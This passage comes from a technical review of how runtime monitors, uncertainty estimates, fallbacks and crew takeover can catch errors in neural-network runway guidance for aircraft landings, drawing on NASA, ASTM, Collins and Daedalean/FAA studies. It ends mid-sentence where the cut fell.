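The monitor built on this work adds up a weight for each atom present in an image and rejects the network's output if the total is too low. It needs only 34 of the 512 atoms. The researchers tested it on images cropped so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. Given one image with the runway and one without, the monitor gave the higher total to the one with the runway 96 per cent of the time.

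This is good evidence that the monitor can notice a missing runway. The study did not test the harder case where the network finds the runway but misplaces a corner, when the runway features will probably all be present. The researchers also extracted the atoms from the test images, including some they later used to evaluate the monitor, so the result needs repeating on new images. They call their method out-of-model-scope detection but define the term by missing internal features, whereas Guérin and colleagues define it by wrong answers, so detection rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

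### Monitoring the output and its stated uncertainty

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. For each runway corner, it outputs a position and a standard deviation, which describes how far the true corner is likely to be from that position. During training, the loss function penalizes standard deviations that are too small or too large for the actual error.

These uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match the network's actual errors. For example, the true corner should lie inside the stated 95 per cent region about 95 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a network could give the same large uncertainty for every image and still be calibrated on average.

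In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained several networks this way on about 10,000 runway images. The best had an average error of half a pixel. The network they chose for their monitoring tests had an average error of 0.8 pixels, and its uncertainty estimates were typically about one pixel. These estimates were slightly too low, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

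Some uncertainty estimates are based on the assumption that errors follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, on which very large errors are extremely rare. This curve fitted the errors on one set of runway images well, but it may not fit other data. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), an Airbus-led study, adds uncertainty estimates to a finished network without changing its position outputs, so engineers do not have to repeat their accuracy tests. On photographs of people, large errors were more common than a Gaussian curve predicts, and a curve with heavier tails fitted much better. For one network, the heavier-tailed curve cut the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 6 percentage points to 0.2.

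The difference between a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed error curve matters most for the rare errors that a safety case depends on. For a point in an image, the probability of an error of more than five standard deviations is about one in 270,000 under a Gaussian curve. Under a heavy-tailed Student-t curve with four degrees of freedom and the same overall spread, it is about one in 180.

Another method, conformal prediction, does not assume any particular curve. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the boxes that a network draws around runways. In outline, engineers run the network on images with known answers, find how much larger the boxes must be for 95 per cent of them to contain the whole runway, and enlarge all later boxes by that amount. The 95 per cent is an average over images like those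 used to set the margin, so it could combine 99 per cent success on ordinary images with 60 per cent on the one image in ten that has glare.

All these estimates come from data, so they are least reliable on unfamiliar images. Valentin and colleagues (2025) warn that a network can be badly wrong but highly confident on such images. A monitor that only rejects uncertain outputs will miss those errors.

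#### Checking corners against the runway's known shape

The 2025 study therefore adds a check adapted from satellite navigation. Satellite receivers can compare signals from several satellites and detect one that does not fit, a method known as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The camera version uses runway corners in place of satellites:

1. The network estimates where the four corners are in the image and how uncertain each estimate is.
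2. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those estimates, giving uncertain corners less weight.
3. The software calculates where the real corners, whose coordinates it knows, would appear in an image taken from that position.
4. It divides each remaining difference by the stated uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up.
5. If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects all four corners.

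Four corners supply eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and attitude account for six. The other two leave room for a check. If the errors match the stated uncertainty, the chance that a good image exceeds a threshold *t* is:

**false alarm rate per image = e^(−t/2)**

A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 good images. If the real errors are 20 per cent larger than the network predicts, the same threshold gives about eight. If the predicted uncertainty is too large, false alarms become rarer but the monitor misses more faults.

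Anyone implementing the published algorithm should check its last step. As printed, it rejects the corners when the probability density is high, but with four corners the density is high when they fit well. The accompanying text describes the correct rule.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check with a mistake their network had made, in which it placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. When they artificially introduced the same error across their validation images, the totals separated clearly from the normal ones. They did not report results for smaller errors, which would be harder to detect.

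The check also fails if the network's corner estimates are all wrong in a consistent way. If the network locates the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, some aircraft position will fit them perfectly and the total will stay low. The researchers acknowledge this limit for correlated errors. The method also suits the approach better than the landing roll, because the two nearest corners are behind the aircraft soon after touchdown. A runway alignment system would have to use other surveyed markings.

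### Checking agreement over time and with other sensors

An aircraft cannot jump sideways, so a monitor can check that the network's successive estimates of sideways position change smoothly. At 60 metres per second and heading 10 degrees off the centreline, the aircraft moves sideways by about 1 metre between images taken ten times a second. If the estimate changes by 3 metres from one image to the next, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. A slow drift passes this check. An error that grows by half a metre per second exceeds a 4-metre tolerance after eight seconds without producing a jump.

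A monitor can use an inertial unit to detect drift in the network's estimates. The unit measures acceleration and rotation, from which software calculates how the aircraft has moved. This calculation becomes less accurate with time but is good over a few seconds, so the monitor can compare it with the movement implied by the network's outputs. The monitor will still miss a constant error. For example, if the network follows the wrong painted line from the first image, the changes in its estimates will match the aircraft's movement.

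Detecting a constant error requires an independent position, for example from a satellite receiver and a runway survey. The receiver has errors too, and they limit the check:

**largest safe alarm threshold = network's tolerance − receiver's largest error**

If the tolerance is 4 metres and the receiver can be wrong by 1.5 metres, the monitor has to raise an alarm when the two positions differ by more than 2.5 metres. A network error of just over 1 metre can then cause a false alarm if the receiver is wrong by 1.5 metres in the opposite direction. If the receiver can be wrong by 2 metres, the threshold falls to 2 metres, and almost any network error could cause a false alarm. The receiver's accuracy therefore determines how accurate the network has to be in normal use, and the network may have to be much more accurate than its tolerance suggests.

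### Finding the rules by simulation: SYSAI and R2U2

Many of these checks need limits that separate safe operation from failure, and engineers have to find those limits. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center do this with two tools. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) explores a system in simulation before it enters service. The R2U2 monitor checks rules during operation, including rules about how long something lasts.

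In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu applied both to a simulated drone that taxis along a runway. A network estimates the drone's distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images, and a simple controller steers. SYSAI runs the simulation, records how far the drone strayed, and fits a statistical model to the results so far. It then concentrates further runs near the estimated boundary between success and failure. Each run takes about three minutes, so this saves a great deal of time.

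The training images all came from 9 a.m., and SYSAI found that the system worked well only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway. The researchers also moved a black square around the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square did no harm in most places, but it could make the system fail when it was near the horizon or close to the nose wheel.

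In a follow-up, He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, turned such findings into about 30 rules for R2U2. They include the following:

- The network's outputs must stay within a set range, must not jump, and must not remain frozen for long.
- The aircraft must not be well to the right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than ten seconds.
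- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m.
- Dirt must not cover a sensitive part of the image for long. Conventional software locates the dirt, and the monitor compares its position with SYSAI's map.
- The system must not switch back and forth between components too often.

When a rule fails, R2U2 can switch to a conventional fallback or to a second network. In one example, one network performed better overall but the other handled dirt better, so the monitor changes networks when dirt appears in certain places. A short delay before an alarm prevents brief, harmless errors from triggering a switch.

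The rules need as much review as any other safety requirement. He and Schumann allow operation until 2.30 p.m., although they report that performance drops after 2 p.m., and the earlier study found it satisfactory only until about 1 p.m. The ten-second rule suits taxiing, where the first study limits speed to 5 metres per second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the centreline moves nearly 9 metres sideways in ten seconds. At 30 metres per second, early in a landing roll, it would move 52 metres.

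The rules about position also use the network's own output during the run, so a steady error that looks plausible satisfies all of them. Neither study reports what share of failures R2U2 caught or how often it raised false alarms. The studies therefore offer a good method for writing rules but no miss rate to use in a risk budget.

### Three monitors on the same landing images

Dario and colleagues report rates for an operational design domain (ODD) monitor, an image monitor and an internal-state monitor, which they tested together on LARD, a public collection of runway images. Only 64 per cent of the synthetic training images fell within their ODD, which shows that a data set can fail to match its specification. They removed the rest and trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

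The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were normal for an approach. It could not check weather or light, because the images came without that information. The image monitor used the four measures from Torens and colleagues, and the internal-state monitor used ranges of values from the network's last layer. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a false box, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70 per cent.

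The network was wrong on 20 per cent of the images. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images. The more useful rates below are shares of either the images the network got wrong or the images it got right.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 20% | 19% |
| Internal state | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and internal state | 37% | 25% |
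| All three | 48% | 39% |

The ODD and image monitors did barely better than rejecting images at random. Only the internal-state monitor was clearly more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one. Together, the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images and caught 48 per cent of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors.

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, and the combined detection rate is close to the sum of the separate rates. Monitors that rejected different images at random would produce much the same result, so this is weak evidence that each one recognises errors.

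The researchers also added fog, blur, noise and extra brightness to the test images. With light noise, the image monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8 per cent of all images. With medium "frosted blur", the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the image monitor caught only 16 per cent of those errors. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the internal-state monitor caught 6 per cent of those errors. Noise disturbs the values that the internal-state monitor examines, so it can fail when the network does.

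The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, and better ones may exist. They conclude that the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical systems. The combination also misses one error in two, which is too many for a risk budget that assumes the monitor misses one in 100.

### Measuring a monitor

The number that belongs in the risk budget is the miss rate for hazardous errors:

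**miss rate = hazardous errors without an alarm in time ÷ all hazardous errors**

For the runway system, the hazardous errors are the sustained ones, so the team should count each sustained error once, however many images it lasts. A monitor that detects an error lasting 200 images but misses another lasting 10 has caught 95 per cent of the bad images but only half the errors.

An alarm that comes too late counts as a miss, so the team also has to measure the delay between the start of the error and the alarm. Just after touchdown, the aircraft may be less than three seconds from the runway edge. At ten images a second, a monitor that waits for ten bad images in a row uses one of those seconds and leaves less than two for the fallback to take over and correct the path.

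The team should count false alarms per approach or landing. If a monitor raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000, and each landing has 300 images, then 26 per cent of landings will have at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut that to about 0.03 per cent. In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups, for example because a runway has unusual paint, so the team has to measure the rate on whole landings rather than rely on this calculation.

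The team needs all these figures separately for each condition that matters, such as low sun, rain, night and worn markings. An overall average depends on how many test images come from each condition, and test sets rarely have the same mix of conditions as real landings.

#### How a 99 per cent detection rate can mislead

Suppose a team tests its monitor on 10,000 images for which the network's output is wrong. Of these, 9,900 show heavy fog, darkness or severe blur, because such images are easy to produce. The other 100 are clear images for which the output is plausible but wrong by several metres.

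| Wrong outputs in the test | Number | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog, darkness or severe blur | 9,900 | 9,880 | 0.2% |
| Clear image, plausible output | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1% |

The team reports a detection rate of 99 per cent and enters a miss rate of 1 per cent in the risk budget. In service, however, crews do not use the system in heavy fog or darkness. If nine in ten hazardous errors now occur on clear images, the miss rate is:

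**0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.72**

With one hazardous error in 10,000 landings, undetected misleading guidance occurs in about 72 landings per million, but the team's budget shows one per million. Every number in the test report is correct, but the test set contains the wrong mix of errors.

The 100 clear images may also be weaker evidence than they appear. If they all come from the same ten seconds of one landing, they amount to one event. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 separate hazardous errors, and the monitor would have to detect every one. If such errors occur once in 10,000 landings, collecting 300 would take about three million landings.

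The team therefore has to produce errors on purpose. It can shift the network's outputs artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did with the outputs for the runway's far end. This is a fair test of monitors that compare outputs with a runway survey or another sensor, but it cannot test monitors that examine the image or the network's internal values, because changing only the output leaves those normal. For such monitors, the team has to search for conditions in which the network itself fails, as SYSAI does, and then show that failures in the simulator resemble those on a real runway.

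## Handing over to a fallback or to the crew

When a monitor raises an alarm, a fallback or the crew has to take over the steering in time to keep the aircraft on the runway. In runtime assurance, the trusted monitor itself switches to a trusted fallback before the aircraft crosses a safety limit.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, a control engineering design that pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. Lui Sha, one of its inventors, described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

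The standards body ASTM turned the idea into an aircraft standard, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Its trusted parts are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, which are the fallbacks. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but says it may also suit parts of piloted aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, say the trusted parts need the assurance level that the supervised function would otherwise need. For the runway alignment system, that is level A.

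### Finding the last moment to switch

The team first defines the safe states, which for the landing roll are those with every wheel on the runway. ASTM calls the edges of this region predefined bounds, and if the aircraft crosses one, the runtime assurance has failed. The monitor therefore has to switch at an earlier limit, the trigger threshold. The 2017 edition of the standard listed the delays that the gap between the two must cover: reading the sensors, deciding, starting the fallback and waiting for the aircraft to respond. For steering, this gives:

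**switching limit = distance to the edge − drift during the delays − drift during recovery − position error**

For example, on a runway 45 metres wide, an aircraft with its outer main wheels 8 metres apart can move 18.5 metres sideways from the centreline before a wheel reaches the edge. If it is moving at 60 metres per second and points 2 degrees off the centreline, it drifts sideways by 60 × sin 2° ≈ 2.1 metres each second. With half a second of delays, it drifts 1.0 metre before the fallback acts. If the fallback can then reduce the sideways speed by 1 metre per second every second, the aircraft drifts another 2.2 metres before it stops moving outwards. The satellite receiver may also be wrong by 1.5 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 18.5 − 1.0 − 2.2 − 1.5 = 13.8 metres from the centreline.

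At 5 degrees, the drift is 5.2 metres per second. The delays now use up 2.6 metres and the recovery 13.7, so the limit shrinks to 0.7 metres. A monitor with a fixed limit of 13.8 metres would switch far too late. The limit therefore has to change with the aircraft's heading and speed, which ASTM allows.

A more general method is to simulate the fallback from the aircraft's present state, many times a second. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) count a state as safe if the simulated aircraft stays within every limit during the fallback manoeuvre and finishes in a condition that the fallback can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. The safe region therefore includes only states from which the fallback can recover. It also depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the model assumes a dry runway but the real one is wet, the tyres may not grip well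 enough to make the predicted turn.

### What a wait of ten cycles costs

Paul and colleagues' ten-cycle rule stops brief disagreements between the networks from removing guidance, but the aircraft may drift throughout the wait. The table shows how far it drifts at 60 metres per second.

| Cycles per second | Wait | Drift at 2 degrees | Drift at 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 1.0 metre | 2.6 metres |
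| 10 | 1 second | 2.1 metres | 5.2 metres |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 20.9 metres | 52.3 metres |

At 20 cycles per second and 2 degrees, a 45-metre runway is wide enough to allow for the wait. At one cycle per second, the aircraft drifts nearly half the runway's width, and a wheel goes off the edge more than a second before the announcement.

Paul and colleagues do not specify the cycle rate. Their training images came at one per second, and a developer could easily assume the same rate in flight, though it need not be. The requirement would be safer if it stated the wait in seconds, because a later change of computer could not then lengthen the wait unnoticed. The wait also adds to the other delays. If those take half a second and recovery takes 2.2 metres, even the 20-cycle version uses 4.3 metres, more than half of the 8 metres available in the earlier example of a 20-metre runway.

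### When control may return

A fallback can be temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, the network later regains control, and the system may then switch rapidly back and forth near the limit, which engineers call chattering. The usual remedy is to make the conditions for returning control to the network stricter than those for taking it away. For example, the monitor might switch to the fallback at 13.8 metres but allow a return only inside 5 metres, after ten seconds without an alarm.

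The fallback brought the aircraft back near the centreline, so the aircraft's position does not show that the network has recovered. If low sun caused the error, the sun is probably still low. During the approach, there may be time to check the network's outputs against another source before trusting it again. A landing roll lasts about half a minute, so a terminal handover is simpler and loses little. ASTM's 2017 edition advised treating repeated handovers in one flight as a possible sign that the supervised function is not working properly.

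### What flight tests have shown

The best-established example is automatic ground collision avoidance, which protects fighter pilots from flying into the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, when it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* gives NASA's sequence as predicting the escape paths, predicting the threat, deciding whether to evade, then evading and notifying the pilot. The system does not wait for the pilot's agreement, because a pilot in a hard turn may be disoriented or unconscious.

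Singletary and colleagues tested their method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The method blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, rather than switching all at once. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and area, and the system prevented it every time. This is good evidence for the switching method on a real aircraft, but the system was supervising a human pilot, not a neural network.

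In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which runtime assurance supervised a neural network. The network planned how to avoid another aircraft, and a conventional planner prepared an alternative. The runtime assurance system predicted where each plan would lead, assessed both, and selected one. The cases included a moving storm cell and a network the team had deliberately made defective. The demonstration supports the design, but Cofer's slides give no failure rates to use in a risk budget.

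*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the safety of a planned flight test of a neural network autopilot flying in formation. The team would rehearse every scenario in simulation and fly some tests with a scripted controller in place of the network. A safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time.

### Why perception is harder than control

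In the Collins demonstration, the other aircraft reported its position by radio. The monitor therefore had the positions of both aircraft and could detect when the network chose a bad manoeuvre. If a network supplies the position and that position is wrong, a monitor that relies on it will calculate a safe path from the wrong place.

Fenn and colleagues point out this circularity in a related pattern, where the system replaces uncertain values according to the operating situation, because recognising the situation is "itself the perception problem". ASTM's rule has the same consequence, since trusted parts may not use untrusted data directly. The monitor therefore needs another source or a way to check the data first.

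The monitor, however, can do an easier task than the network. Steering requires a continuous, accurate position, but to prevent an excursion the monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is inside the switching limit. A receiver with an error of 1.5 metres is good enough for that on a 45-metre runway. Because the monitor tracks the aircraft and does not compare positions, small network errors will not set off the alarm, but the alarm also comes later. On the 20-metre runway, the same calculation leaves a limit of only 3.3 metres at 2 degrees, and none at 5 degrees, where recovery alone needs more room than the runway has.

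Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a neural network used for taxiing, with monitors that use satellite positioning, inertial sensors and vision. The monitors can let the aircraft continue, slow it down or halt it, so it does not have to stop completely whenever there is doubt. Halting is nearly always safe at taxiing speed, but an aircraft that has just touched down does not have that option.

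### Letting the monitor use the network's output

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, ask whether a monitor can ever use a network's output without losing its guarantee. They test this on simulated road vehicles. A learned driving program steers the car, while a monitor uses a laser scanner and conventional geometry to find obstacles that the program has missed. The monitor detects that an obstacle exists but not what it is, and it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. In the earlier design, the monitor brakes for any obstacle that seems close, including one in the next lane. In the new design, it also takes the lane markings from the learned program, so it can limit braking to obstacles in the car's own lane.

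Bansal and colleagues allow this under the following conditions:

- The borrowed output must be independent of the function that the monitor protects, meaning that neither feeds the other. Lane detection qualifies because it does not feed obstacle detection or depend on it.
- The monitor may not use anything upstream of the protected function, such as a shared step that prepares the images. One fault there could mislead both the function and its monitor.
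- They exclude outputs downstream of the protected function as well, because these would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

The guarantee applies when only obstacle detection has failed, the sensors are working and the obstacles are stationary. If the lane markings are wrong too, the new design can be worse than the old one. In an invented example, a lane error causes an accident 20 per cent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and half of all lane errors mislead the new monitor. When both functions fail, the accident risk is 92 per cent with no monitor, 20 per cent with the old monitor and 56 per cent with the new one. Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car with wrong lane markings is in danger anyway.

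In ten runs with a missed obstacle in its lane, the car hit the obstacle every time with the learned program alone and never with either monitor. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished one of ten runs with the old monitor, seven with the new one, and all ten with the learned program alone. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the missed obstacle to the planner, which could try to find a new path before the monitor forced a stop. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

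These tests were small and used injected faults, and the lane markings were assumed to be correct. Independence is also a weaker claim here than in an aircraft safety case, because both outputs come from one learned program that uses the same sensors. Glare could make both outputs wrong even though neither is an input to the other.

Under these conditions, the runway system's monitor may not use the network's own estimate of the centreline, because estimating the centreline is the function the monitor protects. The monitor might use a separate network that detects vehicles on the runway, if the aircraft already depends on that network being right.

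### Which fallbacks remain during a landing

Nagarajan and colleagues' coverage rule requires that, wherever the network operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the team must add it or forbid the network from operating there. The rule is hard to meet during landing because fallbacks become unavailable one by one as the aircraft descends.

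The figures in the table are for the example aircraft on a standard 3-degree approach at 60 metres per second. A real project would have to establish its own figures.

| Fallback | When it stops being enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional guidance | At about 100 feet with a basic radio beam; with the most capable kind, it lasts until the aircraft stops | Many airports lack it |
| Go-around | Below about 30 feet the wheels may touch; on the runway, it ends once the crew select reverse thrust or too little runway remains | The aircraft still has to land somewhere |
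| Braking on the runway | Not available before touchdown; above about 56 metres per second (110 knots), it cannot stop the aircraft in time from the centreline at 2 degrees | It does not steer |
| Crew takeover | When the time left is shorter than the crew's response: 7.8 seconds after touchdown at 2 degrees, 0.9 seconds at 5 | It depends on what the crew can see and how quickly they react |

The go-around figure comes from a calculation like the one for the switching limit. The aircraft descends at 3.1 metres per second. If the system and engines need 1.5 seconds to respond, and the aircraft can then slow its descent by 1 metre per second every second, it loses nearly 10 metres (about 32 feet) of height before it stops descending. A go-around is the most forgiving fallback in the air, because the aircraft can climb away without knowing exactly where the centreline is.

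Braking alone may not keep the aircraft on the runway. An aircraft that decelerates at 3 metres per second squared needs 600 metres to stop from 60 metres per second. At 2 degrees off the centreline, it would move 21 metres sideways in that distance, so a wheel would leave the runway at about 40 knots. Under the speed criteria the authorities agreed, that is at least hazardous but not automatically catastrophic. On a wet runway with half the braking, the wheel would leave at about 87 knots, which is catastrophic.

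Only the most capable conventional guidance covers the whole landing by itself. Where a runway lacks it, the worst gap in coverage comes just after touchdown, when the aircraft is still moving fast and a go-around may soon be impossible. The rule then requires the team to either install another source of steering, such as a satellite receiver with surveyed runway coordinates, or exclude that runway. In the pilotless version of the system, crew takeover is not an option.

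### Whether the crew will catch the error

Safety cases have long relied on the pilot as the final fallback. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, reports that current safety assurance depends on transferring authority from an automated function to a human. It warns that the crew's understanding of the aircraft's state can come to differ from the state the automation is using. A network with misleading output creates this situation. If the display wrongly shows the aircraft on the centreline, a pilot who cannot see the runway has no reason to doubt it.

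Even with a clear view, the pilot has to notice the drift, decide the automation is wrong, and take control. If that takes four seconds, the pilot can save the example aircraft only when its heading error is below about 3 degrees. An alert shortens the first step, but only for errors the monitor detects. The crew therefore offer little independent protection against errors the monitor misses, unless they can see the runway and are looking at it.

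Flight tests can overstate how well a pilot works as a fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the safety pilot as the prevailing catch-all fallback in tests of autonomous aircraft, but a test pilot knows the scenario and is waiting for something to go wrong. If the system makes one sustained error in 10,000 landings, an airline pilot who makes 200 landings a year with it would meet such an error about once in 50 years, and nearly all of that pilot's experience would be reason to trust the system.

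A team that wants to count crew recovery in its risk budget needs trials with pilots who do not expect the failure. It should measure the share who recover in time, because an average response of two seconds can hide a few pilots who take six. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, each with a different pilot, because a pilot is truly surprised only once. This makes it hard to justify relying on the crew for more than a modest share of the risk reduction needed to meet a target of one in a billion.

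One example in ASTM's standard gives the pilot a more defensible role. An automatic fallback is the first line of defence against a learning autopilot's errors. The pilot is the second, able to disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly, and has to step in only when the automatic fallback fails.

The wording of the alert also affects the response. The flight management system has to announce the condition "lateral position determination failure", which describes an equipment fault and leaves the pilot to work out what to do. "Go around" or "steer manually" would save time. Airliners' collision avoidance systems recommend a manoeuvre for the pilot to fly, whereas the fighters' ground collision avoidance system flies the manoeuvre itself. Only the automatic approach can work when less than a second is available, as at 5 degrees.

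### What false alarms cost

In its 2017 edition, ASTM told manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers because they undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. In the earlier risk budget, the strict check raised false alarms a hundred times as often as the loose one, in one landing in 1,000 rather than one in 100,000.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each land four times a day makes 1.46 million landings a year. If every false alarm comes on the approach and leads to a go-around, the loose check causes about 15 needless go-arounds a year and the strict check about 1,460. Each one burns fuel, adds to the crew's workload and puts the aircraft back into busy airspace.

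The effect on trust may matter more. With one sustained error in 10,000 landings, about one alarm in eleven from the loose check is false. With the strict check, ten in eleven are, so crews will soon learn that an alarm usually means nothing. Suppose they come to disregard one in ten. If the system leaves the response to them, misleading guidance then goes uncorrected in about 1 landing in 100,000:

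**10⁻⁴ × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per landing**

In theory, the strict check reduced this figure to 10⁻⁷. The actual figure is 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times higher than the theoretical one and ten times higher than the figure for the loose check with crews who always respond.

With automatic switching, the crew cannot ignore the alarm, but a needless handover still leaves the aircraft with one fewer fallback. The team can reduce this drawback by matching the response to the time available. At 1,000 feet, the system can switch to conventional guidance and tell the crew, who can continue the approach if that guidance is good enough for the landing. At 100 feet, there is no time to investigate, so the same alarm has to trigger a go-around.

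## Estimating the risk per flight from errors in single images

Tests of a network give an error rate per image, but the safety assessment needs the chance of hazardous guidance per landing. No fixed factor links the two figures, because an image error has to pass through several steps before it endangers the aircraft:

1. The network misjudges something in the image, such as the position of a runway edge.
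2. Conventional software converts the image measurements into an aircraft position. The same image error can matter more from farther away.
3. A filter combines the positions from successive images, which removes brief errors but keeps lasting ones.
4. A monitor rejects some of the wrong positions.
5. The autopilot or pilot steers by the positions that remain.
6. The aircraft moves off course by an amount that depends on how long the error lasts.

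### The visual landing system of 2021

In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) followed errors through the first four steps for a real system. Their study came out of a year of joint work by Daedalean and the FAA. The system guides light aircraft towards a paved runway by day, from 2 nautical miles away to 0.3 (about 560 metres). Its guidance ends before the landing roll, which Paul and colleagues' system covers.

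A camera under the wing takes six images a second. One network finds the runway in the image, and tracking software follows it from image to image. In the second stage, four networks of the same design receive a small crop around the runway. Their averaged outputs estimate six quantities that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the point where its edges would meet if extended. Conventional software combines these with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude. A filter then smooths the result.

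Balduzzi and colleagues assessed two uses. In one, a display advises a pilot who can see the runway. In the other, the guidance feeds the autopilot of an aircraft with no pilot.

| | Pilot assistance | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
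| DAL for guidance and for monitoring | C | A |
| DAL for finding the runway | D | D |

The assessment rates a loss of guidance with a warning as minor, even without a pilot, because it assumes that the aircraft can land another way or abandon the approach. After touchdown, the aircraft may be unable to do either.

The study also includes two fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure condition and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They cover unannounced loss of guidance and unannounced wrong guidance, the two failures that appeared in flight tests. Unannounced wrong guidance occurs when the guidance is wrong and the warning function also fails. The guidance can be wrong because the system locks on to the wrong runway or an object that is not a runway, the database has the wrong width, or the system keeps extrapolating after losing track. The tree has no event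 for the networks misjudging the shape of a correctly identified runway, although most of the study's analysis concerns that error. The published trees also give no probabilities. A complete tree would need an event for this shape error and a probability for every event.

### Two flights and eighteen approaches

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried the prototype on two flights in Florida with FAA staff on board. The study's summary reports eighteen approaches, but its appendix includes plots of twenty.

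In clear weather, the system gave good guidance to a runway that had appeared in its training data. It gave guidance on two of four approaches to a runway it had never processed. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, the system's reported uncertainty rose, and it withheld guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. It also lost the real runway for a few seconds during deliberately abrupt turns, because the onboard computer could run the detection network only once every 1.4 seconds.

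The second flight began before sunset, with strong glare. The system performed well on another new runway but underestimated the aircraft's distance and height. On the last landing, the light was too low for the system's stated operating conditions, and it did not find the runway. FAA pilots reported that, in the evening light, they could see runways the system did not detect.

The flights mainly helped to find causes of failure and provided very little evidence about failure rates. Even eighteen perfect approaches would be consistent with a failure rate of about 15 per cent. The out-of-distribution monitor was off because it was unfinished, and the only reference for the aircraft's true position was a GPS track with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. For most of the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of that track. The system measures sideways angles from a point 2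 kilometres beyond the start of the runway. At the end of its range, 0.3 degrees is therefore about 13 metres, and some of the test runways were only 23 metres wide.

### From image error to position error

The system underestimated distances and heights on the second flight because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one farther away, so the system uses the width to set the scale. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, every estimate is 6 per cent too low, so 1,000 metres of distance becomes 938 and 60 metres of height becomes 56. The angle of descent is still right because it depends on the ratio of height to distance, so a monitor that checked only the angle would miss the error.

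Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated how much small errors in the six image quantities change each position output. When the aircraft was within a kilometre of the runway and lined up with it, these errors changed distance, height and descent angle very little. When it was farther out or well to one side, small errors in some of the angles had much larger effects. A team should therefore set the network's error limits in metres of aircraft position, separately for each part of the approach, because an average error in pixels would hide these differences.

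#### A guarantee for new images

To estimate how large the errors would be on new images, the study divided each error by the uncertainty the networks predicted for it. If the predicted uncertainties are right, these ratios average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. On the validation images, the averages for the six quantities ranged from −0.11 to 0.28 and the standard deviations from 0.51 to 0.73, so the predicted uncertainties were generally too large.

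The study then put limits on how far the true averages could be from the measured ones. At its chosen confidence level, the formula works out as:

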